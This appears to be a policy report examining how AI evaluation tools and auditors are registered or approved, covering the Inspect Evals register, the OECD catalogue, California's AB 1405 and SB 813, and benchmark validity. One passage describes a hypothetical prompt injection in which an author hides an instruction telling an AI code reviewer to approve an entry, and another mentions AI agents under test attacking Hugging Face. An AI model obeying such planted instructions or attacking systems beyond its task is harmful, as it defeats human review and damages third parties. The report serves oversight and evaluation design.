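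UK AISI's *Evals*, a wider index of benchmarks that run on Inspect, was similar. Most entries gave a subject, the number of test items and a link to a paper. SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, appeared twice, from two collections, and neither entry had a warning, although Arcadia had named SWE-bench the previous autumn as an example of problems with underlying data. The index did include some quality information volunteered by a contributor to RExBench, which tests whether AI agents can extend published research. On one task, the contributor reported that an agent succeeded in 100% of runs with the converted copy and 66.67% with the original. Those figures represent three successes in three runs against two in three, so the gap could easily be chance.

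UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), the package page for the 23 November release, includes an invitation to add evaluations to the register but does not mention the promised quality scores or a checklist. The maintainers could have added them to individual entries without mentioning them there, so this is weak evidence that they don't exist. Still, nothing on the project's pages from June to November confirms that the maintainers kept their promise.

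Over the same period they restricted who could change the library. In late May they still welcomed bug fixes from anyone. By 25 September, according to UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.22.0* (2026), they accepted pull requests only from contributors they had already approved, and the rule was still in place in November. Anyone else could report a fault and upload logs that demonstrated it. The maintainers, who now work at a London nonprofit called Generality Labs, give no reason on either page. Many open-source projects were under similar pressure. In February, GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026) had announced a setting that limits pull requests to a project's collaborators, one of several measures to help maintainers manage incoming contributions.

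Asking for logs should improve the quality of complaints and save the maintainers from reading poor patches. But the June guide told authors to submit register entries through pull requests, and the November page does not explain how an unapproved author should submit one. Unapproved authors may be able to use the submission form that the maintainers also offered on GitHub in June.

### How the OECD fills its catalogue

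The OECD catalogue includes guidelines, certification schemes and staff workshops as well as software, so a check on code could cover only part of it.

Anyone can submit a tool to the OECD's catalogue, whether or not they made it. On the form, *Submit a tool to the Catalogue of Tools & Metrics*, contributors describe the tool in at most 80 words, explain its background and purpose, choose categories and declare their relationship to it. They must also give at least one link, and a link to a Slack workspace is enough. The OECD's permanent staff, the Secretariat, then review the submission for accuracy and objectivity. This review covers only the entry, since the OECD states in a disclaimer that it has not vetted the tools themselves.

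The OECD also automatically collects popular software from GitHub, measuring popularity by stars (public bookmarks) and forks (copies that other programmers make to work on). In July 2026 it described the technical tools as mostly repositories in the 99th percentile for stars and forks, but elsewhere on the same page it put the cut-off for automatic collection at the 90th percentile for each of its AI principles, such as fairness or transparency. The two passages may describe different stages or different groups of software, but a developer can't tell from them how popular a tool must be. A new tool with few stars will enter only if someone submits it, however sound it is.

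The OECD then uses ChatGPT to label each collected tool with the principles it serves, its purpose, its intended users and the stage of an AI system's life when they would use it. The OECD reviews these labels. To find metrics, which are formulas for measuring properties such as fairness, it searches Papers with Code, a database that links research papers to their software, and again uses ChatGPT for some of the labels.

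Wrong labels can hide a tool as effectively as a rejection. If ChatGPT got each of four labels wrong 5% of the time, with independent errors that nobody corrected, a user who filtered on all four would miss about 19% of the tools she wanted. The OECD does not give an error rate for the labels or explain how it reviews them.

Twice a year the OECD, with help from business, trade union and civil society groups, invites organisations to add tools and update their entries. It removes any entry that nobody has updated for two years. This rule clears out abandoned projects with little effort, but it measures activity rather than quality. A sound benchmark may need no changes, since its questions should stay the same. The OECD could remove it because its authors consider it finished, yet keep a weak tool indefinitely if its owner keeps updating the entry.

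The catalogue's nearest thing to quality information is its collection of use cases, in which people describe their experience with a tool and give advice. A frank account from a hospital that tried a questionnaire and found it useless would help other hospitals. However, the hospital has little reason to write one, while the tool's seller has a strong incentive to find a satisfied customer to write a favourable account.

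### Whether users would read it

Some users check quality themselves, as the AISI and CAISI staff who replied to Arcadia did. But these were eight specialists, and their habits are a poor guide to what a hospital group or a small company would do. Neither Inspect Evals nor the OECD has published figures on how many visitors read about a tool's quality before using it.

The register's layout helps a little. On the Hangman page, the advice to review the code appears above the installation commands, so people who follow the instructions pass it at least once. They may not act on it, because each user would have to do work that a shared list could have spared them. A company without programmers cannot review the code at all.

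A single score could mislead users, although it would be quicker to read than a checklist. If an evaluation met 19 of 20 standards and failed only the one on correct answers, it would still score 95%. The maintainers have suggested basing their quality marks on existing automated checks and checks that AI agents can perform. In the Inspect Evals checklist of April 2026, the agents' checks mostly covered code, tests, documentation and licences, so a score based on them would reward tidy programming. Questions about the validity of the name, data and scoring were in a separate section. A checklist that put validity first and allowed "not checked" as an answer would serve users better.

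Even simple facts on a list can be wrong. The AISI index lists MLE-bench, a test of machine-learning skill, as having one item, although the accompanying description mentions 75 competitions. Anyone who filtered out very small benchmarks would miss MLE-bench.

The maintainers could test whether users respond to quality marks by adding the marks to a random half of the entries and comparing how often people install the weaker tools in each half. If the marks made no difference, that would seriously weaken the case for leaving the choice to users.

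### What an AI reviewer can miss

Claude checks for "runnability" by reading the code without running it. An evaluation with a dataset and a scorer can still crash on the first question because a download link no longer works, or run to the end with a broken tool that makes every model fail. Black and colleagues asked for the log of a completed task, but the register does not require one.

An author also controls nearly everything Claude reads, so a dishonest one could hide an instruction in the code telling an AI reviewer to approve it. This attack is known as prompt injection, and Inspect Evals lists a benchmark for it. Nobody has reported a prompt injection against the register, and a maintainer still has to merge each entry, but the security check needs to withstand a hostile author more than any other check does. It can also miss harmful code that is downloaded later.

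The maintainers do not give an error rate for Claude's reviews. They could estimate one by planting known faults in copies of sound evaluations and counting how many Claude finds. A reviewer that only read the code would miss faults that appear only when it runs.

A short trial run would catch many of the rest. In their May 2026 guide, the maintainers asked anyone who fixed a bug in an old evaluation to run it on a few questions, and suggested a limit of ten. They asked less of anyone adding a new register entry. The trial of Hangman Bench took about 12 minutes for 100 games, so ten games would add little time to a review, though a complex test of AI agents would need far more time and a secure environment. Ten questions would expose a dead link or a scorer that rejects every answer, but they would be less likely to reveal a faulty answer key, which even a sample of 100 can miss.

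## The case for approving evaluators rather than tools

A careful check of a tool covers one version of it, and tools go out of date quickly. Black and colleagues aimed for new tasks to last only 12 to 24 months before models saturated them. If a listing body takes six months to review a benchmark that stays useful for 18, a third of that time has passed before the benchmark appears on the list.

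Some people would therefore approve the evaluators and let them choose the tools. A competent evaluator can notice that a benchmark has become too easy, repair a scorer that rejects correct answers or write new questions without waiting for a listing body to agree. The evaluator can also keep its questions private. With a public list of approved benchmarks, developers can see which tests their models are likely to face and train for them.

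The evaluator also controls much of what determines a score, including the testing software and the level of effort. A careless team can make a dangerous model look harmless even on an excellent benchmark, and approving the benchmark does not prevent this.

Some questions have no benchmark. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack. No listing body could have approved a tool for that job beforehand. The work required investigators who could develop a method as they went.

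There may also be far fewer evaluators than tools. If there were 40 evaluators, examining each for 200 hours would take one reviewer a little over five years, compared with 66 years for the benchmarks in EvalEval's store. A listing body can also question an evaluator about its work and withdraw approval if the answers are bad, whereas the maker of a faulty benchmark may have moved on to other research.

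The idea has political support. More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 calling for standards for independent evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Nearly 30 countries backed a joint statement in favour of independent evaluations. This support isn't evidence that a government can tell good evaluators from bad ones, which California will soon have to try to do.

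### Compulsory registration under AB 1405

On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors, California's term for evaluators who work on someone else's behalf. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the text of the compulsory law, which from 1 January 2029 bars anyone from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency.

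A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems for AI that a company needs to comply with state law. California already requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so an audit of whether a developer does so would probably count. A consultancy that runs a virology benchmark for a client's own information probably would not need to register. Much of the testing this report has described so far may therefore fall outside the law.

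To register, an auditor gives its name and contact details, the California laws under which it audits, any relevant certifications and a description of its services in at most 500 words. It must also supply a standard operating procedure that refers to the standards it applies and explains the basis for any claims it makes about the accuracy, reliability or validity of its methods. This requirement is the closest registration comes to checking tools. But the auditor can black out trade secrets, and it doesn't have to explain the validity of its methods if it makes no claims about it.

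The rules on independence are more demanding. An auditor may accept reasonable pay from the company it audits, but it must refuse the work if it has any other financial, business or employment tie that would reasonably be expected to impair its judgement. It also may not audit anything it designed, built or ran for that company, so a consultancy that set up a developer's safety controls can't audit them. This rule covers work done for the audited company, so it doesn't appear to stop an auditor from testing with its own benchmark.

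People move between auditors and the companies they audit, and the law restricts this in both directions. An auditor may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, held a role at the audited company with material responsibility for the matter under audit. People conducting an audit may not seek or accept a job with the company while the audit is under way. An earlier version of the bill would also have barred such jobs for 12 months afterward. Under the final law, an auditor can apply to the company once the report is finished, so one who hopes to work there may be lenient during the audit.

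Each report must set out the audit's scope, the results with supporting documents, and whether the company followed its own safety standards. It should suggest a remedy for each deficiency where appropriate. It must also describe the audit's limitations, including anything within the scope that the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in evidence or access. For example, an honest auditor would disclose here that it had only a saturated benchmark for one of the risks. Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for ten years, which would let an investigator re-examine the choice of tools.

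The auditor gives this report to the company it audited. The law does not require either of them to publish it.

AB 1405 treats licensed accountants differently. Those who follow their profession's standards count as having met the bill's rules on independence, and also its rules on reports if their reports address the required subjects. The state's Board of Accountancy investigates complaints about them.

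Anyone can report misconduct by a registered auditor through the agency's website, and the agency may investigate. Any violation is grounds for removal from the registry and for referral to the Attorney General. The agency must first give the auditor written notice and a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. Once the ban on unregistered audits begins, a removed auditor will lose all its covered work in California, so removal is a serious threat if the agency is willing to use it.

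### Voluntary designation under SB 813

AB 1405 creates something like a register, in which the state records what auditors report about themselves. The other law, *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), comes closer to an approved list. An auditor can ask the agency to designate it an "independent verification organization", a title for those with demonstrated expertise in assessing an AI system's risks and in identifying the metrics and methods for doing so.

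Applicants must name the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods they propose to use, and supply documents that allow the agency to verify their claims. The agency would thus treat an evaluator's choice of tools as evidence of its judgement. Proposing to measure dangerous knowledge with a benchmark whose answers had been online for years, without taking precautions against contamination, would count against an applicant. But the official reading the application would have to recognise the problem, so the agency would need much the same expertise as a body that reviews tools.

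In writing its criteria, the agency must consider at least four things:

- whether the organisation can assess risks and identify suitable metrics
- whether it has staff with enough technical expertise
- how it manages conflicts of interest
- whether it is free from the control of the companies it assesses

An organisation may charge those companies market rates, but it may not accept payment that depends on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. Grounds to consider include misrepresentation, poor documentation, conflicts of interest and lapses in cybersecurity.

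The organisation reports to the agency and the legislature once a year, starting no sooner than 12 months after designation. In each report, it summarises its methods and notes any changes to the information in its application. If an evaluator replaces a contaminated benchmark in its second month, SB 813 itself does not require it to ask permission or to tell the agency before the annual report. Supporters of approving evaluators want this freedom. But an evaluator could also swap a good benchmark for a bad one, and the state might not find out for ten months or more unless the agency's own procedures require earlier notice.

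An earlier version of SB 813 gave the state a larger role. According to a California Assembly analysis, a new commission would have published standards for assessing AI systems at two levels, one for compliance with the law and one for going well beyond it. The final law has no commission and instead has the agency convene working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, to help it identify standards.

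Companies don't have to hire one of these organisations, but the law gives them a reason to do so. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit performed to a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A law firm writing on Mondaq calls the exact meaning unclear and suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

### The deadlines and the November recommendations

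Nine days after signing the laws, the governor moved some of their dates earlier. The table compares the original dates with those in the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026).

| Duty | Date in the law | Date under the order |
|---|---|---|
| Publish criteria and procedures for independent verification organisations | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
| Open the registry of AI auditors | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
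| Ban on unregistered covered audits begins | 1 January 2029 | Unchanged |

The order sets 1 December 2027 as the date for the registry. The law firm's summary on Mondaq also gives 1 May 2027 in one passage, but that is the deadline for the SB 813 criteria. From December, auditors will have 13 months to register voluntarily before registration becomes compulsory.

The order also required the agency to recommend, by 16 November 2026, whether California should go further by placing verification organisations inside large developers' laboratories and having them check the developers' safety frameworks and risk assessments and test a "kill switch" for powerful models. The agency also had to recommend whether to widen the definition of the incidents that companies must report.

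The agency appears to have met the deadline. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, relaying an Anadolu Agency report, dates the resulting document, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, to 16 November. The governor's office released it two days later. The agency proposes that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

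Under these proposals, verification organisations would need a licence. They would turn the state's standards into testing procedures, receive enough access to the models to carry out the tests, and give regulators their findings without redactions. This last requirement would close a gap in AB 1405, under which the regulator may never see a report. The state would decide what evaluators had to find out and leave the choice of method to them. If a standard required a developer to show that its model could not help a novice make a pathogen, the evaluator could change its benchmark every month without any change to the standard.

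The recommendations have no legal force, and the legislature would have to pass new laws to carry them out. Members can introduce bills from 7 December, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

### Who chooses the evaluator, and who pays

Both September laws still let the audited company pick its auditor. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Assembly member who wrote AB 1405, has pointed out that this can create a conflict of interest. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies, because they want to keep working with them. A ban on payment by results doesn't remove this pressure, because an auditor who receives the same fee whatever it finds can still lose next year's contract.

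Letting developers choose their evaluator could greatly reduce the chance of catching a fault, even if most evaluators are good. Suppose four of five licensed evaluators would each find a certain dangerous fault 80% of the time, and the fifth only 30%. A developer that knows about the fault and chooses the fifth evaluator has a 30% chance of being caught. If the state assigned evaluators at random, the chance would be 70%.

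The November recommendations include considering such a change, with state officials assigning evaluations to auditors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), a memo by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, makes a similar proposal for a federal clearinghouse. It would accredit auditors against minimum standards, assign them to audits as a neutral intermediary and help finance them through industry fees. Garcia and Siegel Singh compare this with the oversight of financial auditors, whom an independent board accredits.

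Assignment also has problems. Evaluators specialise, and a random draw could send hacking experts to assess a biology risk, so the clearinghouse would have to know each evaluator's expertise. The fees in the memo's plan are also opt-in, so a developer with something to hide could stay out unless the law required it to take part.

Companies can also influence an evaluator by supplying its tools. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, by the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of computing credits donated by OpenAI. METR spent the credits on a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack, so the company under investigation supplied both the funding and the tool for the analysis. This doesn't show that METR's findings were biased, and few nonprofits could pay for that much computing themselves.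 But if a model tends to overlook misbehaviour by closely related models, an investigator who relies on it will tend to overlook the same things. California's agency will have to decide whether such gifts count as an interest that impairs independence. That question would not arise if a clearinghouse paid for the computing, but the investigator would still need to check the results with a different developer's model.

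### What each scheme requires of the tools

Singapore's planned certification of testing firms offers another comparison.

| Scheme | How it judges evaluators | What it requires of their tools |
|---|---|---|
| AB 1405 (law) | Auditors supply information about themselves and must use competent staff, but take no entry test | Widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist, and a basis for any claims of validity |
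| SB 813 (law, voluntary) | The agency assesses expertise and independence | A list of proposed benchmarks and methods, with changes reported each year |
| California's November recommendations (proposal) | The state issues licences and can revoke them | Testing procedures that put the state's standards into practice |
| Federation of American Scientists (proposal) | A clearinghouse accredits auditors against minimum standards | None of the memo's four main recommendations is about tools |
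| Singapore (planned) | A certification scheme judges firms against published guidelines | The guidelines recommend specific benchmarks |

None of these schemes would require the listing body to read a benchmark's questions or check its answer key. Singapore's guidelines at least point firms to particular benchmarks, though IMDA named several that were not yet finished. AB 1405 relies on industry standards, which are not yet settled in this field. An auditor that found no suitable standard could comply with that part of the law by using any method it chose.

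### Whether a government can recognise competence

A registry can record facts about an auditor without showing that the auditor is competent. AB 1405 requires auditors to assign people who together have the knowledge and skill for the job, but the agency does not have to check this before issuing a registration number. A firm of three people who have never tested a language model could register by filling in the form, describing a procedure copied from a published standard and paying the fee. They would break the law only when they took on an audit they were not competent to perform.

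Defenders of the law can reply that the threat of removal will deter such firms, and that the agency may add its own professional standards. But the threat depends on someone noticing poor work. The audited company receives the report and has little reason to complain if it is too lenient. Members of the public can complain, but they may never see the report. The auditor's own employees are therefore the most likely source of complaints, so the law's ban on silencing or punishing them matters more than it might seem to.

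SB 813 gives the agency a better chance to judge competence, because the agency can examine an applicant's qualifications and proposed methods. How well it judges them will depend on the criteria due in May 2027. Qualifications and documents are still only indirect evidence of competence, and they favour established firms, much as citations favour established benchmarks.

The agency could get more direct evidence by giving applicants a practical test. It could prepare AI systems, plant a dangerous fault in half of them and ask each applicant to identify the faulty ones. With ten systems and a pass mark of eight correct answers, an evaluator who is right 90% of the time would have a 93% chance of passing, and one who is right 70% of the time would have a 38% chance. With 30 systems and a pass mark of 25, the better evaluator's chance would stay at 93%, but the weaker one's would fall to about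 8%. The agency would need new systems for each round so that applicants couldn't share the answers, and it could only test for the kinds of fault it knew how to plant. This would be expensive, but the agency could also use the systems to check which benchmarks found the faults.

### The cost of registration

In a 2025 letter about an earlier version of AB 1405, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group for software companies, raised concerns that the auditing industry was still developing and that audits were costly, according to a California Assembly analysis. Both points apply to a rule that restricts who may do the work, since such a rule can keep out new firms before anyone has learned which approaches are best.

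Fees could have the same effect. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports that the agency estimated its own costs at $5 million to $10 million a year under the July 2025 version of the bill. The final law differs and may cost less to run. But if it cost $5 million a year and 50 auditors split that equally, each would owe $100,000 a year. A large accounting firm could easily afford that, but a university group that performs two audits a year might give up. This would wrongly exclude an evaluator, and the error would be as hard to notice as the wrong exclusion of a tool. The law caps the fees at the reasonable cost of running the scheme but does not require them to cover it, so the legislature could prevent this by paying part of the cost or charging small auditors less.

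### Good evaluators still borrow tools

The hardest objection to answer is that skilled evaluators also depend on other people's tools. Even CAISI, which has its own expert staff, took Cybench from Inspect Evals. A specialist may well suspect that a benchmark has errors, but someone has to read the questions to find a wrong answer in the key. Without a shared review, every approved evaluator would have to do this separately, and many would skip it and assume that someone else had done it.

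Evaluators could write private tests instead of borrowing other people's, but outsiders can't check private tests. If two evaluators test the same model with different private questions and reach opposite conclusions, a regulator can't easily tell whether one made a mistake or they measured different things. Even an imperfect shared benchmark would settle this more quickly, because both evaluators could run the same version and compare their logs.

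Approving evaluators could still produce useful information about tools. SB 813 requires every applicant to name the benchmarks it intends to use and every designated organisation to report changes. If the agency published these lists with the reasons for each change, others could see when several experts had abandoned a benchmark and why. However, the law doesn't require the agency to publish applications, and organisations may redact their annual reports to protect trade secrets or public safety. A count of how many evaluators use each benchmark would measure only popularity, so the published reasons would have to identify specific faults, such as an error in the answer key, to help others who run the test.

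## The case for approving a tool only for a stated use

A wrong answer key spoils a benchmark for nearly everyone, but other faults matter only for some purposes. A multiple-choice virology test can show a researcher which of two chatbots knows more virology. But a regulator can't use it to decide whether a chatbot would help a novice grow a virus, because growing one takes practical skill as well as knowledge.

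A listing body could approve the test for the researcher's comparison and refuse it for the regulator's decision. The argument for doing so comes from psychological testing, where the theorist Samuel Messick held that researchers should validate the inferences they draw from a score rather than the test itself. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) applies his view to the scoring of machine-written text. On this view, a claim that a benchmark is valid is incomplete unless it states the conclusion that someone wants to draw.

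### From a concept to a decision

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, express the argument as a formula:

M(F) ∧ A → I

The scores of a set of models support an inference only if the scores and some further assumptions together imply it. Different inferences need different assumptions, so the same scores can support one conclusion and not another.

Some of these assumptions concern the meaning of the concept. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, distinguish four levels of measurement. For stereotyping, the background concept is everything people mean by the word. The systematised concept is one explicit definition, such as "attributing a trait to a person because of their nationality". The instrument is the set of prompts and the rules for labelling the answers, and the measurements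 are the labels themselves. Wallach and colleagues observe that AI researchers tend to go straight from the background concept to the instrument. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024) gives the example of asking crowdworkers to label outputs as stereotyping or not before anyone has defined it. Their labels will still produce a score, but a bank using the benchmark can't tell whether the workers shared its idea of stereotyping.

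The tasks also have to cover the concept being measured, and *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) raises the problem that benchmarks for AI agents may not. A benchmark of "tool use" may count only how often an agent's calls to other software succeed, since a program can score that easily. An agent could then score well even if its successful calls deleted the wrong files.

The score then has to hold for tasks outside the test. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that are together sufficient: the test items are independent of the models, which rules out training on them; each item is an independent draw from the same population of tasks; and there are enough items. If a model fails 10 of 500 prompts under these conditions, its failure rate on prompts of that kind is probably between 1.1% and 3.6%. The result may not hold for another language, or for a user who tries again after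 a refusal. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition exam. AIME forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, and a good score would not predict how a model handles larger numbers.

Finally, a hospital that relies on the 2% failure rate has to assume that its patients write messages like the test prompts and decide how many failures it can accept, because the benchmark's maker can't do either for it.

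Bean and colleagues also assess a whole benchmark, GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. They judge it generally valid for measuring performance on such problems. Its makers also present it as useful for probing informal reasoning, but to support that use, Bean and colleagues want to know how much of the difficulty comes from reading comprehension and how much from logic. Models also do significantly worse on similar, newly written questions, which suggests that the originals were in their training data. A single verdict on GSM8K could not convey all of this.

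Even a comparison between two models needs its own justification. According to *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), applying the same procedure to both is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid result. Suppose an evaluator runs attack prompts that hackers wrote to break one company's model on a competitor's model. The competitor's model will probably look safer, though a real attacker would write new prompts for it.

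### The same failure rate in two systems

Suppose two systems each comply with 2% of the harmful prompts in a benchmark. One is a public homework chatbot, and 1 in 100 of its prompts is harmful. The other is an assistant for biology laboratory staff, and 1 in 1,000 of its prompts is harmful.

| | Homework chatbot | Laboratory assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts received | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Harmful prompts | 10,000 | 1,000 |
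| Failures at 2% | 200 | 20 |

A listing body could check every question in the benchmark and confirm both scores, yet still be unable to tell the two operators how many failures to expect. If the 2% came from 500 prompts, sampling error alone means the first figure could be from about 110 to 360 and the second from about 11 to 36. The tenfold difference in traffic affects the expected number of failures more than sampling error does.

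Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, made the same kind of calculation with real data. For each category of harmful request, they multiplied the share that a model failed to refuse in the AIR 2024 benchmark by the frequency of such requests in WildChat, a collection of about a million real chatbot queries. Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from early 2024, refused 82.6% of the requests for sexual content and 84.7% of those involving violence or extremism, so it looked about equally safe on both. But 5.93% of the WildChat queries were sexual and only 0.79% involved violence or extremism, which gives estimates of about 10,300 and 1,200 failures per million queries, respectively. Yu and colleagues warn that WildChat is not a representative sample and that only the rough size of the difference is reliable.

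Risk also depends on how much harm each failure does. Yu and colleagues multiply the failure rate by prevalence and severity, but the benchmark measures only the failure rate. If each failure by the laboratory assistant did 20 times as much harm as one by the homework chatbot, the laboratory assistant would do twice as much total harm with a tenth as many failures.

The calculation also assumes that a model fails as often on real harmful prompts as on the test prompts. Yu and colleagues suggest treating a model's failure rate on a benchmark as a lower bound on the risk in use and adding a safety margin, as engineers do. That is prudent when real prompts are at least as hard to refuse as the test prompts. If the test contains ingenious attacks and most users make simple requests, the failure rate in use could be lower than on the benchmark.

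### What benchmark makers document

A reviewer needs to know what a benchmark covers and omits before approving it for a stated use. Two large reviews show how much of this information benchmark makers supply.

Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024. Filtering by keyword and then with a language model left 522, which 29 experts read, keeping 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. Of these, 78.2% defined the property they were meant to measure, but almost half of the definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4% gave any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

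The 53.4% is a generous count, because it includes authors who only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. The percentages are also inexact, because most papers had one main reviewer, and for the 46 that two people reviewed, agreement beyond chance averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, including some that developers use on their own models.

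Yu and colleagues searched machine-learning, language and fairness conferences, along with preprints, for papers that introduced safety benchmarks. One author classified each benchmark and another checked the result. They stopped finding new patterns after about 160 benchmarks and continued to 210 to make sure. This method is good for finding the kinds of fault that exist, but weaker for measuring how common each one is, because the 210 are not a random sample.

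They found that 81% of the benchmarks test only known risks, for example with a fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards). Pass or fail rates are the main or only measure in 79%, and only 34% include a statement of which risks they leave out. Judging by the published table of classifications, the last two figures seem to use different thresholds. The 79% includes benchmarks that only partly rely on pass or fail rates, while the 34% excludes those with only a partial statement of omissions. The gap between the two figures would be smaller if both used the same threshold.

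These findings count heavily against using a high score to show that a model is safe. They matter much less to a developer checking whether last night's update made a chatbot worse at refusing known jailbreaks. A fixed set of known attacks with a pass or fail score is exactly what that developer needs. The failure to state what was left out is more serious, because without that information a user can't tell which of these situations applies.

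Yu and colleagues also found that 94% of the benchmarks acknowledge uncertainty, but most do so with a disclaimer. Some makers report how well their raters agreed or give confidence intervals, but few repeat the test or vary the wording of the prompts. Yu and colleagues found only disclaimers about scope to address the gap between a score and the risk in actual use. A warning that results may not generalise applies to every benchmark, so it can't help anyone choose between benchmarks.

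*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) concludes that the lack of evidence for construct validity makes many benchmarks "largely useless". If validity depends on use, that verdict is as incomplete as a general approval, because neither specifies a use. A benchmark with no evidence that it measures "safety" may still serve the developer with the overnight update. But *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) calls such benchmarks traps, because their stated goals can sound like what a user needs while their questions measure something else. If makers published the results for each question, as the paper's title proposes, a reviewer could check a new use without running the whole test again. A hospital, for instance, could look only at the questions about medicines.

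### What a use-limited entry would contain

Yu and colleagues turned their recommendations into a checklist of 37 items and applied it to AIR 2024. The benchmark fully met seven items, partly met 15 and did not meet the other 15. No pass mark could give a sensible verdict for every user, but the results for individual items are enough to draft an entry for one use, such as the hypothetical one below.

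| Field | Entry for AIR 2024 |
|---|---|
| Approved use | Comparing how often language models refuse harmful requests |
| Version | One pinned copy of the prompts and scoring rules, with the exact model that judges the answers |
| Property measured | Refusal of requests in risk categories taken from eight government regulations and 16 company policies |
| Systems covered | Models that answer a single text prompt, without tools or a product's own filters |
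| Permitted conclusion | "Model A refused more of these prompts than model B", with a confidence interval |
| Conclusions not permitted | That a model is safe, complies with the law or will fail at this rate in real use |
| Known gaps | Long conversations, harms that build up over time, and risks outside the regulations and policies |
| Evidence | Agreement beyond chance between the AI judge and human raters was 0.86, where 1 is perfect |
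| Cautions | A language model wrote most of the prompts, which people then reviewed; the record of the judge's settings is incomplete |

The "property measured" field should distinguish what a model can do (its capabilities) from what it tends to do (its propensities), as Grey and Segerie do. AIR 2024 measures a propensity. A model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon may still be able to explain it, and someone may find another way to get the explanation.

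Approval of a capability test has to permit stronger conclusions from a model's success than from its failure. As Grey and Segerie point out, an evaluation can confirm that a model has a capability but can't prove that it lacks one. If a model breaks into a test network, the evaluator may conclude that the model can break into networks of that kind, but after a failure the evaluator may report only that the model did not succeed with those tools and that amount of effort.

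The same benchmark could have a second entry for a different use, such as estimating how many failures a public chatbot will have per million prompts. Approval for that use would require the operator to have figures for its own traffic and to check that its users' harmful prompts resemble the ones in the test.

Freiesleben and Zezulka describe a four-step procedure, standard in psychological and educational testing, that a reviewer could follow to write such entries. The reviewer defines the intended inference, specifies the conditions under which it would be valid, gathers evidence for and against those conditions, and then narrows the inference to fit the evidence. If a tool supports only part of what its maker hoped for, a reviewer who can only accept or reject it has to choose between a wrong listing and a wrong exclusion. Narrowing the claim may avoid both errors.

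Part of the evidence can come from comparing benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that if several benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others, and the scores should follow those of unrelated tests less closely. The comparison with unrelated tests is especially useful for safety because, as Yu and colleagues note, safety scores may mostly reflect a model's general ability. In that case, a buyer who picks the "safest" model may simply be picking the most capable one. The most direct evidence would show that scores predict how systems behave once people use them, which *Measurement Without Validity* calls predictive validity. A listing body would usually have to ask the systems' operators for the usage records this requires.

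### Whether users would put up with it

Most people who consult a list want a few tools they can trust. They will not write a validity argument for every test they run, and many could not write a good one. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) collected 730 recommended practices from 52 studies of AI evaluation, not counting newer advice on testing agents. A small company with only a few days to check its customer-service chatbot will not work through that many.

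A worked example by Yu and colleagues also shows how easily such an argument can mislead. They estimate that a medium-sized platform faces a copyright liability of about $10,000 a year by multiplying a model's failure rate by the frequency of jailbreak attempts, the chance of a lawsuit, the number of queries and a typical award of about $32,000. They chose the typical award deliberately and offer the result only as a rough illustration. But they label it an expected liability, which depends on the average award, and an operator with no statistician would be unlikely to notice the mismatch. A few awards in the millions pull the average far above the typical award. If the logarithms of the awards follow a normal distribution with the spread they report, the average is about 13 times the typical award and the expected liability is well over $100,000.

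The listing body could answer much of this objection by writing the arguments itself. It would choose a few common uses, assess each tool for them and turn the necessary assumptions into plain questions, such as "Do your users write in English?" and "Can they send more than one message?" Users could answer these without needing to know the theory. The list could also stay short, because someone who first chose "comparing how often chatbots refuse harmful requests" would see only the tools approved for that use. Singapore's starter kit already sorts its core benchmarks by situation.

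Reviewers would not have to start again for each use either. Some philosophers of measurement, following the psychologist Denny Borsboom, treat validity as a feature of the instrument, which is valid if the property it is meant to measure causes the score. Freiesleben and Zezulka regard the two views as complementary, and a listing body can use both. Whether the answer key is right and the scorer works are questions about the tool, so one check serves every use. Full vetting for one use takes 45 hours, and each further use would repeat only the review plan and the validity judgement, which together take nine hours. Assessing each tool for three uses would therefore take 63 hours, and a reviewer could handle 23 tools a year instead of 33. Uses that required new trial runs, such as those in another language, would take longer.

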